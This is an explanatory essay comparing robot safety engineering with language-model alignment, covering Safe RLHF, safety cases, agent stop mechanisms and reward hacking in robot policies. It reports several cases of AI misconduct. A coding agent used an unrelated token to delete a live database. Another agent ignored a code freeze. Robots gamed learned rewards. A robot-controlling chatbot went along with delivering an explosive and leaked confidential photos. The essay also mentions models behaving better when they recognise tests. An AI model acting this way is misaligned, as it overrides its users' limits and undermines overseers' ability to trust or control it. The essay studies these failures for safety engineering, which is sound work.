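Constrained RL has no documented use in commercial robots, but researchers have adapted it for language models. The best-known example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which the Peking University team described as the first method to combine safe RL with RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a related dataset, traces the idea to a safe RL method based on PPO, which OpenAI had tested with a Lagrange multiplier in Safety Gym.

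In ordinary RLHF, people choose the better of two replies. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so people must weigh helpfulness against harm to make a single choice. Dai and colleagues asked for separate judgements. Workers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

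Workers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

The software then trained two models on these judgements. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings to give each reply y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings which replies were worse, and from the safety labels where to put the dividing line. A cost C(x, y) above zero means harmful and below zero means harmless. The estimated chance that people would label a reply harmful is

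P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

so a cost of 2 corresponds to 88%, a cost of 0 to 50% and a cost of −2 to 12%.

Dai and colleagues first wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. RL can't easily guarantee that for every possible reply, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the robot methods.

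The average can hide serious harm, as it can with robots. Nine replies with a cost of −2 each and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −1, which meets the limit if d is 1. A robot that touches nobody has a collision cost of zero, but an especially harmless reply has a negative cost, so it can directly offset a harmful one.

### What the 2023 experiment found

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new replies and judgements, retrained the reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added these to the training set.

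The share of replies that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own test prompts. The chatbot's helpfulness rating from human judges also rose by 364 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time.

This cannot all be due to the multiplier, since the new prompts and judgements would probably have helped ordinary RLHF too. In a more informative comparison, using replies from the first round, training on a single overall preference made the chatbot much more helpful but reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did.

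Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one goal but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This result favours constraints more than the robot experiments, in which a well-chosen fixed penalty often did about as well. However, GPT-4 judged the comparison, and nobody tried a value between 1 and 2.

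The cost model also misclassified about one test reply in seven in the second and third rounds. A robot can often measure a joint's speed or angle directly, whereas Safe RLHF can limit only what its cost model classifies as harmful. Dai and colleagues covered only conversations with one question and one answer, and they recommended adding checks before and after the model. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because Alpaca was a weak model that gave harmful answers to half the test prompts.

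### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later researchers have worked on several of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training to check with high confidence that the true average cost is within the limit. This is closer to the statistical evidence robot engineers use, but it still depends on a learned cost model. The researchers tried it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

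Another problem is that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points this out and proposes a less demanding method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, much as many robot engineers have.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It reports improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness, and adds a separate guard, Beaver-Guard-V. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its reply. This makes the constraint, which began as a way to train the policy, closer to a filter.

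Researchers still use the original work. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* tested a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters, using Dai and colleagues' objective and their published cost model.

No public document appears to show that a company trained a commercial chatbot with Safe RLHF. Meta measured helpfulness and safety separately for Llama 2, but Dai and colleagues group its approach with those that need manually adjusted weights. Researchers now study constrained RL for language models as well as robots, but there is no clear evidence of commercial use in either field.

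It has also returned to robots. Josef Dai, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, all authors of *Safe RLHF*, later worked on SafeVLA.

### Constitutions went the other way

Constitutional AI began with chatbots. Anthropic's 2022 method has two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. Training then teaches the model to produce the rewritten answers.
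2. The model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace people's judgements of harmlessness in RLHF.

Sermanet and colleagues note that people have to write only the principles, so the method scales more easily than collecting human judgements.

Anthropic had used a constitution to produce training data, but when Google applied the idea to robots, Sermanet and colleagues put the constitution in the model's prompt. Google also trained Gemini Robotics-ER on safety questions from the ASIMOV benchmark. *Gemini Robotics* reports that this training and the constitutions both helped when a prompt told the model to swap good and bad.

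### Whether there was ever one field

Some people would say the two fields never split, because robot safety was never part of AI safety. *Gemini Robotics* traces robot safety to hundreds of pages of industrial standards and to research on motion planning, contact forces and control theory. Engineers were building safeguards for robots decades before *Concrete Problems*. Even constrained RL rests on older mathematics, which Dai and colleagues credit to a textbook by Eitan Altman.

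On this view, AI researchers first used robots as an example and later switched to chatbots, while safety engineers carried on as before. The careers described above fit this account well, but it leaves out a smaller body of research on safe learning for real robots, including Recovery RL and the work on Google's four-legged robot. This research used ideas from both fields and continued after OpenAI closed its first robotics team.

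Others think the fields are now merging. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem", just another use of general intelligence. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, which painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts. In similar experiments, described in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave language models control of several robot bodies, including a real four-legged Unitree Go2.

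In an NVIDIA study, an agent running Astra completed 74.8% of simulated handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. 宋 adds that the 74.8% rate depended on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and that the rate was 66.3% when Astra generated the actions directly. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, doubts that the results will carry over to factories. He cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who says that companies collect data on their factory floors that is specific to each site and that general datasets can't reproduce. A model in a distant data centre also responds with a delay and may lose its connection.

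If general models take over, their alignment training will become part of robot safety, because it will affect which orders a robot accepts. But researchers are also adding older control methods to the new models. *VLSA* (2025) uses a vision-language model to identify objects that could be dangerous in context, then a control barrier function to keep the arm away from them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also adds a barrier function to a vision-language-action model, and uses the model's own attention to guide that function. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems prevent collisions.

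Robot safety and language-model alignment methods are coming to be used in the same robots, but for different purposes. O'Shei expects remote models to do high-level planning while predictable control and safety systems stay on the robot. Alignment training could lead such a robot to refuse a dangerous order, and the onboard safety system could still stop it for a person if that training failed.

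## What each field could take from the other

Software agents are the obvious place to try robot engineers' methods on language models. An agent is a language model that does a job by running commands, so it can cause side effects much as a robot can. One accident from April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and its hosting company wrote about it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

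Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recounts that the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential didn't match. It looked for a fix without asking for help, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. The same command deleted the backups stored with the database, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

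The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab had described this delay in February, before the accident, but it did not cover the agent's request. Railway recovered the data, then extended the delay to requests from programs and to backups.

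### A protective stop for software

A robot's protective stop works whatever its policy outputs, but an instruction to an agent works only if the agent follows it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent evidently could still make changes during the freeze.

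For PocketOS, the equivalent of a protective stop would have had to sit in the hosting service:

| On a warehouse robot | For PocketOS's agent |
|---|---|
| A scanner detects a person without using the policy | The service recognises a request to delete live data, whoever sends it |
| The safety controller cuts power to the motors | The service holds the request and suspends the agent's token |
| Brakes keep the robot in place | The database stays online while other changes wait |
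| A person restarts the robot | A person approves or cancels the deletion with a credential the agent can't reach |

Railway's delay does part of this job. It also shows that external safeguards can be easier to build for agents than for chatbots. Software has to interpret a chatbot's paragraph about poison to judge whether it is harmful, but it can recognise an agent's delete command without knowing why the agent sent it. This works only for commands that are dangerous in themselves. It wouldn't catch an agent setting every rental price to zero, because that uses the same kind of command as an ordinary price change.

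A side-effect penalty in training discourages an agent from taking irreversible actions, while Railway's delay made the action itself reversible for two days. *POLAR* (2026) notes that classical planning calls an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the starting state, which is impossible after a robot breaks a vase.

Some researchers want to treat every agent as untrusted. In *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models that advise on industrial processes, the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether to admit it. The idea comes partly from Simplex, the robot design with a simple, verified backup controller. But Simplex needs a backup that can take over, and nobody has a verified controller that can finish an arbitrary programming job. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex to AI agents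 an open question, since agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and calls for three independently certified layers around each agent. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The scores are a good reason not to rely on the agent alone, but they don't show that three layers are necessary or sufficient.

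### Stopping halfway

Engineers who design a stop also have to define a safe state for the machine to stop in. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) defines one for software agents. After a stop signal, an agent should stop making changes, hold or cancel pending operations, save its place, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit clearance.

Agents do not reliably respond well to interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request midway. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures whether an agent issues any further commands after a halt message. Both papers measure whether the agent complies, but a protective stop has to work even when the agent doesn't comply.

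*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer equivalent to cutting the power, called RETIRE, for servers that run agents. Each version of a task holds the authority to publish output. When the user changes the instructions, the old version loses that authority, so its late results are not published. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no obsolete output was published.

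*Open questions in physical AI safety*, an essay on how far digital safety methods carry over to robots, draws too sharp a contrast between software, where doing nothing is usually safe, and a drone, which falls if it halts. Suppose an agent moving rental bookings to a new database stops after deleting the old copy of a booking but before writing the new one. A customer then arrives to find no car. Stopping has made things worse, as it did when Agility Robotics' Digit lost the link to its safety controller and fell over.

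Unlike robot engineers, database engineers can group the two steps into a transaction, so that both take effect or neither does. For longer jobs, *POLAR* describes two systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for a separate "undo agent".

Even in software, some things can't be undone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting steps from an agent's conversation doesn't reverse a file write or a request already sent to another company. The model's server may also keep intermediate calculations from the deleted steps. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these calculations changed a later decision even though the text was gone.

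### Operating conditions

Robot makers also state the conditions in which a machine is fit to operate, and NVIDIA's Halos falls back to a safe state when camera images no longer meet those conditions. For PocketOS's agent, the conditions could have been one project, the staging environment and the credentials supplied for the task. The agent would then have had a reason to stop and ask when a credential didn't match, and a token limited to staging would have enforced that limit even if the agent ignored it.

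Recent government advice is similar. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents jointly with the NSA and agencies in four other countries. The agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage that TinyFish quotes. CyberScoop reports that the guidance also recommends short-lived credentials and human approval for high-impact actions.

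Stating the conditions is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a pallet truck, because customers buy the agent partly for jobs they haven't thought of yet. Approvals can also become less useful, because someone who has to approve 200 harmless actions a day may stop reading them.

### Errors that do not come at random

The analogy with robots is weakest for failure rates. Unlike relays, copies of a model make the same mistakes. Suppose 500 companies each run an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of deleting live data. If the errors are unrelated, one deletion happens every two days on average, and a recovery team that can handle five a day will almost never fall behind. If all the agents run the same model and one rare condition triggers the error everywhere, all 500 deletions could happen on the same day, about once every three years. The average rate is the same, but the recovery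 team could not keep up. *Open questions in physical AI safety* raises the same concern about fleets of robots that share a model.

The 3/n rule for failure-free hours would also mislead if a model recognised the test and behaved better during it, because more hours of testing would increase confidence in the model without making it any safer.

PocketOS's agent shows a third difference. When it met an obstacle, it looked for a way around it, which a failed relay does not do. This needs no bad intent. Kenji Urada did something similar in 1981, when he climbed a safety fence to repair a robot arm. Safety engineers plan for such shortcuts by assuming someone will try them and making them harmless. That method may carry over to agents better than the engineers' calculations.

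### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The argument is based on a hazard analysis, and engineers keep a log of each hazard and what they have done about it. For PocketOS, engineers doing this analysis would have asked what the agent could delete with every credential it could access.

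AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024 and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. The institute's researchers have published templates, including one for arguing that a model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks.

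Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the AI versions depart too far from the original. Most start with a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, not because planes didn't crash in testing. They also object that one template supports a claim with test results without explaining why those results justify it.

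Another complaint is that one influential proposal covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The PocketOS deletion would fall far below that threshold, but the same problem, an agent with too much access, could do much more damage at a hospital or a bank. An analysis that started from the threshold might miss this common cause.

Feakins and colleagues compare safety integrity levels with the levels in AI companies' frameworks, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The two are only loosely alike. An integrity level limits how often a protective function may fail, while the companies' levels mainly classify how dangerous a model's capabilities are and what safeguards it then needs. The closest Feakins and colleagues come to citing a measured reduction in risk is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training method cut scheming, or covertly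 pursuing other goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Nobody can convert those test rates into failures per hour of use.

Extreme harms cause a further problem because engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability can dominate the result. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They accept that this still requires an estimate of the probability, and that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to frontier models.

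Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team that sets out to show its model is safe may well look less hard for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk from the start of development. That answer is stronger for a case that engineers update as they build than for one they write the week before launch.

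### Incident reports

Records of robot injuries are poor, so robotics is not a good model for AI companies' incident reporting. The US studies of robot deaths and injury claims could not establish whether a learned policy was in control. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry lists the model, the coding tool and the hosting service involved in the PocketOS deletion, and records that the token's permissions were too broad. An investigator of a robot accident would want the same kind of detail.

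Such entries still depend heavily on press reports, which can go out of date. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

### When a robot loses permission to act

A robot may have to stop even when it is working properly and nobody is in danger. For example, a supervisor might cancel "clear rack 4" because the bins belong to another customer, which the robot's safety scanner would not detect. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that factories need an approved response for such cases, because a safe action can still be unauthorised and stopping midway can itself create risks.

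For the bin robot, the right response depends on when the cancellation arrives:

- If the robot is driving to the rack, it can pull over and wait.
- If a bin is halfway off the rack, the robot should push it back.
- If the robot is already carrying the bin, it should take it to a holding area.

Some industrial standards already define exits like these. PackML, for example, gives packaging machines a common set of states for pausing and stopping. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking whether such standards cover everything the robot does, then withdrawing permission at random moments to see whether the robot follows the plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

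If the bin is balanced on the edge of the rack for half a second in each 60-second cycle, a tester using random timing alone would need about 360 withdrawals to have a 95% chance of hitting that moment at least once. Timing some withdrawals to hit it deliberately would be quicker.

Gill-Lakhowal's argument is a proposal and does not rest on a factory trial. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* found that no single research field it surveyed provides a complete authorisation check between a robot's model and its physical actions. RETIRE can discard an agent's late output, but a robot may still be holding a bin when it loses its authority to act.

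### Robots that game a learned reward

Alignment researchers have long tested systems for reward hacking. Robot developers now need such tests more than before, because many train policies with a learned reward model that scores each attempt from camera images.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One reward came from a model called Robometer and another from the simulator, which knew exactly which drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training:

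| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13 | 10 |
| RL with Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| RL with the simulator's own record | 24 | 12 |
| RL with Robometer, using corrected images | 22 | 13 |

A developer who tracked only successes would have seen them rise from 13 to 21 and might have released the policy. Robometer also looks accurate in a standard test, because most failures are clumsy attempts that achieve little and are easy to recognise. Given one success and one failure from the original policy, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time, but this falls to 54%, close to chance, when the failure is a wrong drawer.

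Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a policy but also holds it close to its starting behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the original. In simulation, the original policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Suppose Robometer scores both outcomes 0.7 and all other failures 0.2, and β is 1. Those shares would then rise to 23.6% and 19.3%, because both outcomes score higher than the remaining attempts. The actual increases in simulation were larger, at 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points.

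Developers can also use the formula to spot problems before training. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

A related danger is that a robot could learn to exploit errors in a learned success detector. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the model classifies it as successful. On the drawer task, this detector classified 89% of the wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of the real successes.

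General-purpose models have similar trouble when used as judges. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots tried to learn 40 tasks, most of them simulated, from a model's running estimate of their progress. They reached 50% success on 24 tasks with the best reward model, but on only seven with GPT-5. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made the estimates, the robots often found ways to raise them without finishing the task. The paper's own reward model was harder to fool, but *SOLE-R1* warns that it is "not a substitute for robot safety mechanisms".

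Opening the wrong drawer is harmless, but the same error could matter more if a robot fetched drain cleaner instead of vinegar. In the table's corrected images, everything the instruction did not mention was digitally returned to its starting position before Robometer scored the attempt, which removed most of the problem. This correction is easy in a simulator, where the software knows where each object started, but harder in a real kitchen.

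### Goals that generalise wrongly

A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward has no flaws. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the system competently pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only in training. The stacking task is a possible robot example. Before any RL, the simulated policy chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so it could skilfully stack the wrong one.

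Developers can easily test for this by swapping the cubes and seeing whether the robot follows the colour or the place. A success rate from one fixed arrangement can't distinguish the two, however many attempts it covers. In a home, it is harder to know what to swap, since a robot might have learned to rely on the lighting, the owner's voice or the side of the sink where dirty plates usually stand.

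### Attacks, refusals and requests for help

Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, has already spread from chatbots to robots. In one test, a chatbot controlling a robot went along with delivering an explosive device despite its maker's guardrails. Researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford cite the test in a *Science Robotics* paper, which Penn Engineering summarises in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

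Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson are setting up a laboratory, Convergent Robotics, to attack robot models on physical machines from the outset. They expect advanced models to recognise simulations as tests, which would make the results misleading. But physical testing is slow. A tester can send a chatbot 10,000 prompts in minutes, while 10,000 two-minute robot trials would take two weeks of nonstop running. Testers also have to use dummies in place of people, and a model may recognise those as signs of a test too.

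Developers need to repeat refusal tests on the robot because a model that refuses a request in text may comply when it controls a robot. *The case for physical AI safety*, which announces a new institute for this research, cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude steered a robot. When asked, Claude photographed confidential material and gave the pictures to the user, although it would have refused to reveal a user's secrets in text.

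Google's ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a model asks for help when it is uncertain. A useful score would also penalise unnecessary requests, because otherwise a robot that always asked for help would score perfectly. Good test items could be modelled on PocketOS's mismatched credential, with a small obstacle, an easy way round it and a person available to ask.

Publishing failures may be the simplest practice for robot makers to adopt. Luo and colleagues released videos of wrong-drawer failures alongside the successes, and Agility Robotics disclosed Digit's fall. This is easier for a university team, or for a company that has already fixed the problem, than for a company whose current robot still has it. Robot researchers are at least building a forum for this work. *Science of Physical AI Safety Workshop* (Haon, 2026) invited papers on alignment, interpretability and control of robot models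 for a session at a major robotics conference in November 2026.
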